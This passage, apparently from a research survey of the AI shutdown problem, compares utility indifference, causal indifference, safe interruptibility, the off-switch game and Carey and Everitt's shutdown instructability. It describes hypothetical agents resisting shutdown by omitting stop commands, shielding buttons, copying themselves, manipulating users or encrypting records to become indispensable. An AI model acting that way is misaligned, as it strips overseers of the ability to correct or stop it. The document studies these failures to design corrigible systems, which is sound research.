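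Here E[…] is the average over the cases described after the bar. The first part of the formula gives the agent what it would have expected without a press, so it has no reason to prevent one. The second part subtracts what it expects to receive under U_S, so it has no reason to cause one. Suppose an agent managing a building site expects 100 if it carries on and 5 if it shuts down. The compensation is 95, so a press leaves the agent with 100. In a version with more steps, the compensation would keep changing with the agent's prospects.

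By the time the agent observes a press, it can no longer affect the compensation. It can only gain by choosing the second action that U_S ranks highest, so it shuts down. Before the press, its expected utility depends on the probability p that someone will press the button:

p × E[U_N | no press, a1] + (1 − p) × E[U_N | no press, a1] = E[U_N | no press, a1]

The probability p cancels out, so the agent chooses its first action exactly as an ordinary U_N maximiser would if it were sure nobody would press the button. The agent may confidently predict a press, but this doesn't affect its choice. In his lecture slides *The Off-Switch Problem*, Nalisnick lists this as a limitation, since designers may want the agent to take the off switch into account. He adds that the method needs a vigilant human who always inspects the first action.

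Soares and colleagues found two ways this behaviour goes wrong. First, suppose the agent on the building site writes the software for its heavy machinery. Including a stop command would reduce U_N from 100 to 99. Without the command, the machines would keep running after someone pressed the button, which would lower U_S from 5 to −15. The agent leaves the command out because it compares only 100 with 99. The loss in U_S doesn't affect its choice, since the compensation grows to cover it. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will omit the command however little including it reduces U_N and however much omitting it reduces U_S.

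In their second example, the agent receives 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, it expects 5. But it can also build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the formula assigns a value of 10 to building the arm. The arm doesn't affect the coin, but it removes the bad results from the average the agent uses. For the same reason, the agent would dismantle an arm that pressed the button after heads. If it expected its programmers to shut it down after something it considered good news, it would have a reason to change the programmers. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad news, so that the programmers would press it.

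The 2015 design thus fails all three aims in Arbital's reference page *Utility indifference*. In the building site example, the agent has no reason to preserve its switch, and in the coin example, it has reasons both to prevent a press and to cause one. Soares and colleagues note that Armstrong's own version avoids the failure with the machinery, but the agent still acts as if it had false beliefs and so takes bad gambles.

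They also assumed that programmers could write down U_S, which they admitted was unrealistic. An agent that has just started constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped every machine at once. If it had to take the building down first, parts of the agent would have to keep running for days.

### Causal indifference

The coin problem arises because the agent treats the absence of a press as evidence about the coin. Soares and colleagues compared this to "managing the news", which philosophers criticize evidential decision theory for encouraging. That theory ranks actions by what they indicate as well as by what they cause. Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might help.

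Jessica Taylor's causal indifference (2016) takes this approach. The agent imagines that something outside the situation sets the button by hand, and works out what would follow. Researchers call this an intervention and write it as do(press) or do(no press). *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* uses the example of an agent that should make paperclips unless someone presses a button at a particular time, in which case it should pursue a shutdown goal instead. A simple version of the method scores the agent's first action as follows:

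score(a1) = E[U_N | do(no press), a1] + E[U_S | do(press), a1]

Both parts count no matter how likely a press is, so the agent gains nothing by changing that likelihood. The table compares the two methods on the earlier examples, with U_S set to 0 for the coin.

| First action | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the coin | 5 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| Build the arm | 10 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
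| Leave out the stop command | 100 | 100 − 15 = 85 |
| Include the stop command | 99 | 99 + 5 = 104 |

The arm is now worthless because forcing the button to stay unpressed gives the agent no information about the coin. If building the arm would lose any utility, the agent won't build it. The agent also includes the stop command, because a forced press would leave it with machines it couldn't stop. However, the sum depends on the scales of the two utility functions. Dividing every value of U_S by 100 would reduce the benefit of the stop command from 20 to 0.2, and the agent would again leave it out. Designers therefore have to decide how much normal utility the agent should give up to be ready for shutdown, which the 2015 report left open.

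Carey and Everitt also criticize causal indifference for giving the agent no incentive to inform the human properly, because an agent that ignores its influence on the request gains nothing by helping the human make the right one. The agent also can't treat warning signs as evidence that a press is coming. If the operators look alarmed and start walking towards the button, the score still gives the same weight to both possibilities, though a sensible assistant would start making the site safe.

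A critic in the discussion of *Stop button towards a causal solution*, which presents a later design, imagined a more serious failure. The AI locks the doors to its shutdown button and encases the button in shielding. It explains that people now want to shut it down for ordinary reasons, whereas its goal refers only to a wish produced by an intervention. The critic wasn't sure they had understood the design. Still, the objection shows that any causal method has to specify how an agent that plans for imposed requests should respond to a real one.

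### Safe interruptibility

Both kinds of indifference describe an agent that already knows how its world works. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns which ones bring reward, so interruptions can distort what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it back in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time it takes to go outside, the average reward for fetching a box falls from 1 to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes from outside.

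Orseau and Armstrong want an agent to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They treat interruptions as temporary changes of policy, so that they aren't part of the task. When the operators send an interruption signal, the agent switches to a policy they have chosen, such as stopping or stepping back from a cliff. The underlying policy is safely interruptible if it still converges on what would be best without interruptions. This must hold for any rule about when to interrupt and for any replacement policy.

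Interruptions can also prevent the agent from exploring. If the operators always stop it in a certain place, it may never find out what it could have done there. The definition therefore allows the override to fail at first, as long as the probability that it works when someone presses the button rises towards one.

Suppose an agent discounts future rewards by half at each step. If it stays where it is, it earns 0.9 per step, for a total value of 1.8. If it moves to a second location, it can earn 1 per step, for a total value of 2, but interruptions there force it to take an action that earns nothing. If the interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75. An agent that maximises the reward it will actually receive therefore stays put and is never interrupted, which Orseau and Armstrong count as failure. A safely interruptible agent learns to prefer the second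 location, even though it will receive less there.

Some common learning methods already behave this way. Q-learning estimates an action's value from its immediate reward and the value of the best action available at the next step. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action the agent actually takes next. Suppose the best next action is worth 1, but half the time an interruption forces an action worth 0. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning still values the next step at 1, while Sarsa values it at 0.5 and so learns to avoid the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under standard conditions and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. They extend the result to an ideal agent that no computer could run, which learns to act optimally in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate.

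Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, calls interruptibility a subproblem of corrigibility, in which an agent must not learn from one interruption to avoid the next. The proof for Q-learning covers even less. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other and that it tries every action in every state infinitely often. The first condition fails if a robot permanently destroys its off switch or if someone shuts it down for good. The proof also covers only long-run behavior, so it doesn't limit what the agent does while it is still learning. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the operator has designed a correct reward function, whereas Soares and colleagues wanted a shutdown button because the agent's utility function might be wrong.

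### CIRL and the off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a proposal around uncertainty about the goal, which Soares and colleagues had rejected as a route to corrigibility. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which they introduced in 2016, the agent tries to maximise the human's utility but must infer it from the human's behaviour. In their off-switch game, which applies this idea to shutdown, the agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the agent off.

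Suppose the agent thinks an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −15 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0 on average, and switching off is also worth 0. If the agent waits, a human who knows which case applies will allow the action only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The agent waits because the human's decision depends on information the agent lacks, and it needs no separate reward for accepting shutdown.

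Nalisnick gives a general formula for the advantage of waiting. If π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, then

advantage of waiting over acting = E[π(U) × U] − E[U]

With a perfect human, this equals the average loss the human prevents, which here is 0.4 × 15 = 6. It can't be negative in that case, and it is zero if the agent is sure the action is good. It may be negative if the human makes mistakes. In the next table, a fallible human makes the wrong decision 30% of the time, whether the action is good or bad.

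| Agent's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect human | Wait for a human who errs 30% of the time | Highest error rate at which waiting is no worse than acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 6 | 2.4 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 8.75 | 9.5 | 6.425 | 7.3% |
| 0.99 | 9.75 | 9.9 | 6.885 | 1.5% |

At a confidence of 0.60, the agent waits even for the fallible human. At 0.95, acting is worth 8.75 and waiting for the same human is worth 6.425, so the agent acts without permission. Only the agent's confidence has changed, and as it learns more, the human must be more and more reliable for waiting to be worthwhile. Designers could keep the agent very uncertain, but Nalisnick points out that an agent that always sees some chance of harm would always wait, and nothing would be automated. He also thinks it may be hard to ensure that the agent carries out the same action it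 proposed.

Smitha Milli and colleagues (2017) showed that an agent receiving orders from an imperfectly rational person may do better for that person by disobeying. As Carey (2017) states in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, their main condition is that the agent has the right probabilities for the human's values, given what it has observed. Disobedience then doesn't reduce the human's expected reward. In the example, if 0.95 is the right probability, the human gains 2.325 on average when the agent acts without waiting. People who mainly want good results could reasonably regard this as a success.

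In 2025 the philosopher Sven Neth gave two reasons why an agent in the off-switch game might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. The table shows the second problem, since an unreliable human's decision is weak evidence about what the human wants. The first problem matters little when the human is perfect, because waiting then gives the same result as acting if the action is good and a better result if it is bad, so almost any sensible decision rule favours waiting. But when the human makes mistakes, the decision rule matters. Suppose the probability of a good action is 0.6 and the agent judges each option only by its single most likely result. That result is +10 if the agent acts and 0 if it waits for the fallible human, because the human stops the action 46% of the time and allows a good one 42% of the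 time. This agent acts, although an expected utility maximiser would wait. Designers could avoid such a crude rule, but then the result depends on their control over how the agent makes decisions.

Carey thinks the more serious problem is that the agent's probabilities may be wrong. If the agent assigns a probability of 0.95 when the right figure is 0.6, it acts at once and achieves an average of 0, whereas waiting for the fallible human would have achieved 2.4. The same mistaken belief leads the agent both to disobey and to expect that disobeying will help.

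Carey demonstrates this with a game in which a safe action is worth 1 to the human. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, so the agent thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. The agent prefers the risky action whatever the human says, and learning more about the human's values doesn't help. The risky action is actually worth −50 in half of these cases, or 5% of all games, which lowers the average by 2.5. No instructions can make up for this, since the most the human can gain in a game is 2.

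Carey then tries several remedies:

- If the human can order the agent to shut down but the agent decides whether to comply, the faulty agent ignores the order and the average stays negative.
- If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the human can ask for the safe action and then shut down any agent that takes the risky one. The average rises to 0.9.
- If the faulty agent can avoid the place where the order works, it does so, and the average is negative again.
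- If the agent receives a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when it is working properly, and the average is 0.

He also tests what he calls a very naive version of utility indifference, which gives the agent as much for shutting down as it would expect to receive from continuing once it reaches the button. The method works if avoiding the button is slightly worse for the agent than going to it. It fails if avoiding the button is slightly better, for example because the agent can use the button's parts for something else. Making the agent exactly indifferent doesn't solve the problem either, because its preferences then don't determine what it will do. Designers could have the human break every tie, but the agent would then have to defer whenever it could shut down, and would lose most of the autonomy that made it useful.

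A defender of CIRL could reply that the agent should also be uncertain about whether its programmers described the human's values correctly. Carey accepts that the earlier theorems hold if the agent's prior probabilities and reward function are correct. He doubts anyone could meet this condition, since the agent would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and no computer can reason over all possible worlds and values. Milli and colleagues suggested having the agent obey for a fixed number of steps and then check how well its model predicts the human's orders. Carey replies that an agent protected against some kinds of error will still be incorrigible when it has others. He would rather rely on one small module that programmers can verify than on a complete and correct model of human values. That seems right for a shutdown button, which people need most when the rest of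 the system has failed. But his own examples show that the module isn't enough if the agent can avoid it.

### What each model assumes

| Model | The human | What the agent can do | What the agent knows | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference, 2010 | None; a chance event triggers the explosives | Anything before the event | Its own utility function and the odds of the event | Its earlier choices don't depend on those odds |
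| Utility indifference, 2015 | A probability of pressing the button, which the agent's first action can change | Take one action before the press and one after, including tampering and building helpers | U_N, U_S and the probability of a press after each action | It meets five requirements, from shutting down on request to building only helpers that also obey |
| Causal indifference | A request that the agent imagines someone setting by hand | Influence the request or prepare for it | Both utility functions and the effects of each request | It prepares for every request and has no reason to influence which one people make |
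| Safe interruptibility | An operator who designed the right reward function and sometimes overrides the agent | Act repeatedly, except when overridden | What it learns from experience | It converges on what would be best without interruptions |
| Off-switch game | Someone who knows what an action is worth to them and decides perfectly or with some error | Act, switch off, or propose an action and wait | The right probabilities for the human's values and how reliably the human decides | It prefers to wait for the human |
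| Carey's faulty learner | Someone who knows their own values and gives orders | Obey, disobey or, in some versions, avoid the button | A reward function that may be wrong, though it has no doubts about it | The human has a strategy with a positive average reward |

The failure on the building site shows why these results are hard to compare. Soares and colleagues prove that a utility-indifferent agent won't give up anything to make its machinery obey a stop command. The off-switch game has no such machinery, because the agent can only act, switch off or wait, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' result can't show whether a CIRL agent avoids this failure. Likewise, their result about deferring to a rational human can't count against utility indifference, because Soares and colleagues' 2015 model doesn't include the human's utility and so can't distinguish a wise press of the button from a foolish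 one.

Translating one model into the other requires choices that the original paper did not make. An example is the case where the action is good with probability 0.95, the human is perfect, and a utility-indifferent agent can act before the human has a chance to press the button. If U_N measures what the action is worth to the human, the agent values acting at 8.75. It values waiting at 10, because it considers only cases without a press, and a perfect human allows only good actions. So it waits. If U_N is instead a fixed formula that gives the action 10 regardless of what the human wants, acting and waiting are both worth 10, and the agent acts immediately if waiting lowers its payoff even slightly. The human then gets 8.75 on average instead of 9.5. Soares and colleagues describe U_N as possibly flawed, which fits the second reading better, but their mathematics allows both, so the same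 theorem applies to both agents even though only the first defers to the human.

The proposals also mean different things by "success". Orseau and Armstrong's robot succeeds if interruptions don't change what it learns about the task. A robot that fully meets this standard will still go back to the harmful action after every interruption if its reward function contains Carey's sign error. This doesn't contradict the proof for Q-learning, which assumes the reward function is correct. Carey's game doesn't refute Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either, because they assumed that the agent had the right probabilities. Carey disagrees with them about what programmers can achieve, which can't be settled by a theorem in either model.

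The same difficulty affects claims to have solved the problem. In Holtman's view, Armstrong introduced indifference methods without fully working out how to implement them. Soares and colleagues then tried to implement them and proved that their attempt failed, which Holtman says created a myth that corrigibility is extremely hard. He says his own later work supplies the missing details, with proofs.

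Holtman's 2020 design is an advance, but it doesn't overturn the 2015 proof, which concerns an agent that acts exactly like a U_N maximiser until someone presses the button. Holtman's maintenance penalty changes the utility function, so that proof doesn't apply to his design. But his own proof assumes that helpers obey shutdown commands, the requirement that the 2015 design failed to meet.

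## The shutdown problem as a common test case

Carey and Everitt set out to build one model that could represent both Soares and colleagues' shutdown button and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game. This model supplies the general framework, one of the four things they listed as missing, and the other three depend on it. Their formal definition, shutdown instructability, sets conditions on an agent's behavior in the model. Their theorems explain why the property matters by showing how the human fares when an agent meets those conditions. Their algorithm searches for a policy that meets them.

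In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the 2023 paper, Carey (2024) explains why the paper uses a causal model. Calling a system controllable presumably means that the overseer's instructions causally affect what it does. Carey compares this with research on fairness, where early definitions used only the statistics of decisions and later ones depended on whether a person's race or gender had causally affected the outcome. Statistics are also a poor test of control, because a chatbot that stops whenever its users get bored will usually stop when they ask it to, even if it ignores the request.

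### Building a causal influence model

Carey and Everitt's running example is a future, highly capable chatbot whose developers trained it to maximise the time a user spends talking to it. The user may or may not value the conversation. The chatbot can steer the conversation in ways that affect whether the user asks it to stop. If the user asks, the chatbot can open a new chat window and carry on.

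A causal influence model starts with a list of variables, each with a finite number of possible values. Some are decisions, which the agent controls, and some are utilities, which measure how well things turn out. The rest describe the world. The chatbot model has six variables:

| Variable | Meaning | How it gets its value |
|---|---|---|
| L | Whether the user values the conversation (1) or not (0) | A fair coin toss |
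| M | Whether the chatbot manipulates the user (1) or not (0) | The chatbot decides |
| H | Whether the user lets it continue (1) or asks it to stop (0) | H = L if M = 0; H = 1 − L if M = 1 |
| O | Whether the chatbot tries to continue (1) or stop (0) | The chatbot decides after seeing H |
| S | Whether it keeps running (1) or shuts down (0) | S = O |
| U | The user's utility | U = S × (2L − 1) |

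The last column contains the model's structural functions. Each one determines a variable's value from the values of others, sometimes with a random draw, though here only L's function uses one. U is 1 if the chatbot keeps talking to someone who values the conversation, −1 if it keeps talking to someone who doesn't, and 0 if it shuts down. Manipulation in this model reverses the request, so manipulated users ask the chatbot to stop exactly when they would be better off continuing.

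Decisions have no structural function. The modeller specifies only what the agent can observe when it makes each decision, and a policy supplies the rule from observations to choices. Once the policy is fixed, the random draws determine every other variable, so the average of U can be calculated.

The model can also be drawn as a diagram, with an arrow into each variable from the ones it depends on. The arrows can't form a loop. In a real conversation, each side responds to the other, but a modeller can avoid a loop by giving every message its own variable, so that each message affects only later ones.

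An intervention replaces a variable's function with a fixed value and leaves the other functions unchanged. Suppose the chatbot never manipulates anyone and ignores every request. The users who ask it to stop all dislike the conversation, so their average utility is −1. Now suppose a software fault sends a stop request for every user, which is the intervention do(H=0). H is 0 in both cases, but the request now carries no information about L. Half of all users like the conversation, so the average utility under the intervention is 0.

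The modeller can also replace one function with another, for example to describe a user who has become careless about asking. The modeller can also work out what would have happened to a particular user by keeping the random draws fixed. Suppose a user dislikes the conversation, but the chatbot manipulates them and they don't ask it to stop. With the same L and no manipulation, they would have asked, so the manipulation caused them not to ask.

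These tools work only if the modeller has the right structure, and for some purposes the choice of structure is partly arbitrary. Carey gives an example with Q-learning. If the modeller treats the whole learner as an agent that maximises reward, the agent has an incentive to influence the next state of its environment to get more reward. If the modeller instead defines the agent as only the part of the same learner that picks the action with the highest estimated value, the effect on the next state becomes a side effect and the incentive disappears. A test based on a policy's consequences is less exposed to this problem than one based on incentives, because relabelling the agent's goal doesn't change what happens to the user. But it needs more information, because calculating the user's average utility requires the functions as well as the arrows, while the arrows alone are sometimes enough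 to rule out an incentive.

### The chain from D1 to U

Carey and Everitt define a shutdown problem as any causal influence model with one agent and two decisions that contains this path:

D1 → H → D2 → S → U

The agent first makes decision D1, the human makes request H, and the agent then makes decision D2. The system shuts down or keeps running (S), and the human receives utility U. In the chatbot example, M is D1 and O is D2. The path can run through other variables, and the model can also contain variables outside it, such as L.

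Each of the common ways of resisting shutdown interferes with some part of this chain. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) lists several that a capable agent might try, including disabling its off switch, making promises or threats, copying itself to new servers and blocking access to its power source. Promises and threats change H. The others leave the human free to request shutdown but break the link between the request and S.

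That connection is why Carey and Everitt separate D2 from S. In their definition, S is 0 only if the system and all its subagents have shut down. Consider the agent on the building site that left the stop command out of its machinery. When asked to shut down, it may sincerely try to, in which case D2 is 0, but the machines keep running and S stays at 1. The agent made the mistake at D1, and a model that did not distinguish deciding to stop from stopping would not represent it.

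The separation also covers the opposite case, in which the human cuts the agent's power and the agent's second decision makes no difference. Being able to cut the power may not help if the agent manipulates the human. Suppose the chatbot always tries to continue, but a stop request cuts its power. If it doesn't manipulate its users, those who dislike the conversation stop it, and the average utility is 1/2. If it does, those who like the conversation stop it and the rest keep talking, so the average is −1/2.

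Carey and Everitt also let the human follow any rule. The off-switch game covered perfectly rational people and "Boltzmann-rational" people, who make mistakes but choose the better option more often when more is at stake. Neither kind of person is more likely to choose the worse option than the better one, so that game cannot represent the manipulated user, who chooses the worse option every time. Carey and Everitt's model can represent this user, as well as an overseer who panics, never looks at the screen, or makes more mistakes after the agent has flattered them.

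The drawback of this freedom is that the modeller has to specify in advance what the human will do, because the human in the chain is a function rather than a player with a strategy. If that description is wrong, the verdict on the agent is wrong too. In CIRL, by contrast, the human and the agent are partners in a game, so one can ask what a sensible human would do in response to the agent's policy.

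The shutdown problem can serve as a common test because the chain does not include the agent's own goal. An agent might maximise a utility function with a compensation term, try to infer the human's values, or have learned behaviour that nobody can summarise as a goal. Each design produces a policy, and the modeller can put any policy into the same chain and see how it affects U.

### What counts as success

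Carey and Everitt say an agent solves a shutdown problem if its policy is beneficial, meaning that the human's expected utility is at least zero. They assume that the human's utility function U already reflects any dislike of risk, so expected utility is the right measure.

One policy for the chatbot, "respect-obey", doesn't manipulate the user and does what the user asks. Users who like the conversation continue it and get 1, while the others stop it and get 0, for an average of 1/2. Another policy, "manipulate-invert", distorts the user's request and then does the opposite of it. A user who dislikes the conversation ends up asking for more, so the chatbot shuts down.

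The chatbot has eight possible policies in all, since it can manipulate or not and has four ways of responding to the request. Their average utilities follow from the functions above:

| Response to the request | Without manipulation | With manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Do what the user asks | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Do the opposite | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always continue | 0 | 0 |
| Always shut down | 0 | 0 |

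Six of the eight policies pass, including the one the developers' training would be likely to produce, a chatbot that keeps talking whatever anyone says. It averages 0 because the users who enjoy the conversation gain exactly as much as the others lose. Averaging may be fair if L describes uncertainty about a single person, but if L describes a population, half the users are stuck with a chatbot they can't turn off, and the other half's enjoyment does little to justify that. The pass also depends on the even split. If only 40% of users value the conversation, the same chatbot averages −0.2 and fails, while respect-obey still averages 0.4.

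Carey and Everitt let zero stand for whatever level of utility is required, so designers can set a stricter test by moving the zero point. If designers subtract 0.25 from every outcome, only respect-obey and manipulate-invert still pass. No choice of zero point will separate those two, since they give every user the same result, but the user controls the respect-obey chatbot, while the manipulate-invert chatbot just happens to guess right. To tell them apart, Carey and Everitt add conditions on the agent's obedience, the human's vigilance and the harm from shutting down.

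### Rival statements of the problem

Philosophers have stated the shutdown problem as a list of things an agent should do. Thornley wants agents that:

1. shut down when someone presses a shutdown button;
2. don't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button;
3. otherwise pursue goals competently.

He is concerned with agents that could interfere with the shutdown button. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is easy to shut down because it doesn't know that people can do so and couldn't stop them if it did. He includes the third requirement because, if the only agents researchers can make safe to shut down are useless, developers may choose to build useful agents that aren't safe to shut down.

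Thorstad changes this list in three ways. He replaces the button with any shutdown request. He limits the first two requirements to specified circumstances, because people may want different shutdown behaviour in different situations. He also drops the ban on causing a shutdown request, since he sees nothing obviously wrong with an agent that encourages people to stop it when it is about to cause a catastrophe. In his "catastrophic shutdown problem", the agent must comply with shutdown requests, and not prevent them, when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe.

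| | Thornley | Thorstad's catastrophic version | Carey and Everitt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | A button press | Any shutdown request | Any shutdown request |
| Preventing the signal | Forbidden | Forbidden if the agent's actions would lead to existential catastrophe | Counts against the agent if it lowers the human's expected utility |
| Causing the signal | Forbidden | Allowed | Counts against the agent if it lowers the human's expected utility |
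| Usefulness | Must pursue goals competently | Must pursue goals competently | The human's expected utility must be at least zero |

The same chatbot can pass one of these conditions and fail another. If it always shuts down at once, it passes Carey and Everitt's success condition with a score of 0 but fails the other two, because it doesn't do anything competently. If it ignores every request and keeps talking, it again passes Carey and Everitt's condition with a score of 0, but it clearly fails Thornley's first requirement. It violates neither of Thorstad's shutdown requirements, because an unwanted conversation is not an existential catastrophe.

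Thorstad's narrow version suits his purpose, since he is examining arguments that AI threatens human survival. It suits designers less well, because they don't know in advance which shutdown requests will matter, and an agent that complies only in a catastrophe has to recognise one. Designers who doubt the agent's judgement have good reason to want it to stop in ordinary cases too.

Thorstad seems partly right about causing shutdown requests. Suppose an agent finds a serious error in its own work and tells its overseer, expecting her to shut it down. Read literally, Thornley's second requirement forbids this if the agent is trying to get the button pressed. In Carey and Everitt's chain, the warning is a decision at D1 that leads to a better-informed request and a higher U. But dropping the ban altogether would also allow an agent to escape a difficult job by frightening its overseer into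 pressing the button. Thorstad would have to rule that out through the requirement to pursue goals competently, and Carey and Everitt would rule it out only if the fright and the abandoned job pushed average U below zero.

The statements also differ in which failures they allow. In Thornley's formal model, the agent can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely, but it always shuts down immediately once someone presses the button. The model guarantees his first requirement, so his theorems concern the second. Carey and Everitt's model allows for an agent that ignores a shutdown request, or tries to comply and fails.

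Thorstad thinks that Thornley's model leaves out the request itself. His dog would prefer to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. An artificial agent might likewise prefer to keep running until a person asks it to stop, because the request is evidence that continuing would be harmful. In the chatbot example, continuing is worth 0 to the user on average before any request and −1 after an honest request to stop, so a chatbot that cared about its user would stop. But the request is evidence of harm only if the chatbot hasn't manipulated the user. If it has, a request to stop means that the user likes the conversation. Thorstad's point helps with an agent's behaviour at D2, but less with its behaviour at D1, before anyone has asked for anything.

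### Is shutdown a good test of corrigibility?

Carey and Everitt limit the human to one instruction with two possible values, which keeps the proofs manageable. They think solving this restricted problem is probably key to solving the general one, in which people give many kinds of correction over a long period. Once a system has shut down, it is unlikely to resist if its programmers inspect it, rewrite its goal or replace it. Thornley adds that what people want may change, and that it might be hard to redirect agents built to serve their earlier wishes. With a working shutdown button, people could shut those agents down and build new ones, though he notes that this may raise ethical questions about how to treat them.

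The model has only one request, but a long interaction can be represented as many such models. To examine the hundredth step, the modeller treats the agent's hundredth decision as D2 and all its earlier decisions together as D1. An agent that responds properly at every step can be stopped at any moment. An agent that fails to respond to 1% of requests looks reliable in a single test, but if its failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure over 100 requests is about 63%.

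The test's most obvious omission is any correction other than stopping. Suppose the users who dislike the chatbot's conversation would get 0.5 if it changed the subject. A chatbot that always stops on request but never changes the subject still averages 0.5, while one that accepted both instructions would average 0.75. The test doesn't measure this difference because H can't express "carry on, but differently". The switch to electric cars in Holtman's factory was a correction of this kind. Thornley himself points out that corrigibility in the 2015 sense requires more than shutdown.

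Defenders of the test can answer that programmers who want a different goal can shut the agent down, change the goal and restart it. This works if they know what to change. An agent could comply with every shutdown request and still hide a flaw in its goal, so that the programmers restart it with the flaw in place. The chain ends with one shutdown and its effect on the human, so a modeller would have to add the restart separately. Stopping an agent can also be far more expensive than redirecting it, in which case people will put off requesting a shutdown.

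Defining "shut down" is a harder problem, because the main argument for the test depends on it. Cutting the power is enough for a simple machine, but it could be dangerous for a system that runs an electricity grid and useless for one that has handed its work to other agents. Carey and Everitt say that ideally the agent should cease to influence the world and responsibly return control to the user. For the grid system, those two aims conflict until the handover is complete. If the modeller sets S to 0 when the computer loses power, an obedient agent may black out a city. If S becomes 0 only when the operators have taken over, the agent keeps running the grid in the meantime and has some influence over how long a responsible handover takes.

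Delegation makes the boundary unclear as well. S covers subagents, but the modeller has to decide which of the people, programs and companies that an agent has set in motion count as subagents. Holtman had the same trouble with his hobby club. Soares and colleagues raised the question of what shutdown should mean in 2015, and Carey and Everitt found that it had received little attention since. Their framework requires the modeller to specify a function for S, but it can't determine which function is right. If the function leaves out a helper that is still running, the model will record a successful shutdown even though the helper can still resist the next correction.

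## Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt's test of average utility doesn't distinguish a chatbot that respects its users from one that manipulates them and then does the opposite of what they ask. They therefore add three conditions. The agent must be obedient, ensure that the human is vigilant, and be cautious. They use the term "shutdown instructable" for an agent that meets all three conditions.

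### The three conditions

Let x be the information the human has when making the request. Let U₀ be the utility the human would get if someone set S to 0 by hand and left everything before it unchanged, including whatever the agent did with its first decision. Then:

- Obedience: P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1. If someone forces a shutdown request, the system shuts down with probability one.
- Vigilance: if E[U | x] < E[U₀ | x], then H=0. The human asks for shutdown whenever, on their information, what the agent is going to do is worse on average than shutting down. The agent ensures vigilance if this holds with probability one.
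- Caution: E[U₀] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down leaves the human with at least neutral utility on average.

The agent on the building site that left the stop command out of its machinery is therefore disobedient, even if it tries to stop. Obedience also covers requests that the human would never actually make, since the intervention do(H=0) sets the request directly. Carey and Everitt define a weaker version that drops this requirement. A policy is weakly shutdown instructable if it ensures vigilance, is cautious and obeys every request the human actually makes, so that P(S≠0, H=0) = 0.

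A system can be weakly shutdown instructable all along without ever being obedient. For example, a chatbot might never manipulate anyone but ignore the stop button. Instead, it watches users' faces and stops talking to the ones who look bored. Users press the button exactly when they are bored, so in the logs a shutdown follows every request. If a software fault then sends a stop request for every user, the chatbot keeps talking to the half who look happy.

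Ensured vigilance requires that the human ask for shutdown whenever it matters, though the human may also ask when it is unnecessary. This rules out a chatbot that obeys its users but manipulates them into asking for more of a conversation they dislike. Carey's thesis describes vigilance as the overseer's role, and obedience and caution as the agent's. Under the formal definition, however, an agent does not qualify if its overseer is not vigilant, regardless of who is to blame.

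Caution stops an agent from making itself indispensable. Suppose an agent that runs a company's payroll encrypts the only copy of the records with a key that nobody else has, and then does the job badly. The company's utility is −4 if it keeps the agent and −10 if it shuts the agent down, so the manager sensibly doesn't ask for shutdown. The agent is obedient, because it would stop if she asked, and she is vigilant, because not asking is the better choice. The company is still worse off by 4. The agent isn't cautious, because E[U₀], the expected utility under shutdown, is −10.

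Carey and Everitt describe a cautious agent as one that people can always shut down without loss, but their formula requires this only on average. Suppose an agent encrypts the records in one company out of ten, so that shutdown there has a value of −9, and leaves the others in good enough order that shutdown has a value of 1. The average is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so the agent satisfies the formula even though shutting it down at the company with encrypted records causes a loss.

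Agents can also fail the condition without doing anything underhand. A clinic might rely on a scheduling agent for so long that its staff forget how to book appointments. If losing the agent would then leave the clinic worse off than the neutral level, the agent isn't cautious, even though it only did its job well. To pass, it would have to keep the staff in practice or leave them instructions they could follow. That is probably a good requirement, but it is more than most people would mean by "not making itself indispensable".

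### Vigilance depends on what the agent will do

The formula for vigilance doesn't require the human to pay attention, as the ordinary English word does. It compares shutting down with the agent's actual policy, not with what would happen if the agent kept going. If the agent is certain to stop in some situation, its policy can't be worse than shutting down there, so the human doesn't need to ask it to stop.

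Suppose a user never asks the chatbot to stop, even when bored. If the chatbot stops when asked and also when the user looks bored, this user counts as vigilant. If it stops only when asked, the user is no longer vigilant, even though their behavior hasn't changed, because they now sit through conversations they dislike.

This is reasonable for safety, because a request matters only if something would go wrong without it. But it means an agent can "ensure vigilance" without making anyone more watchful.

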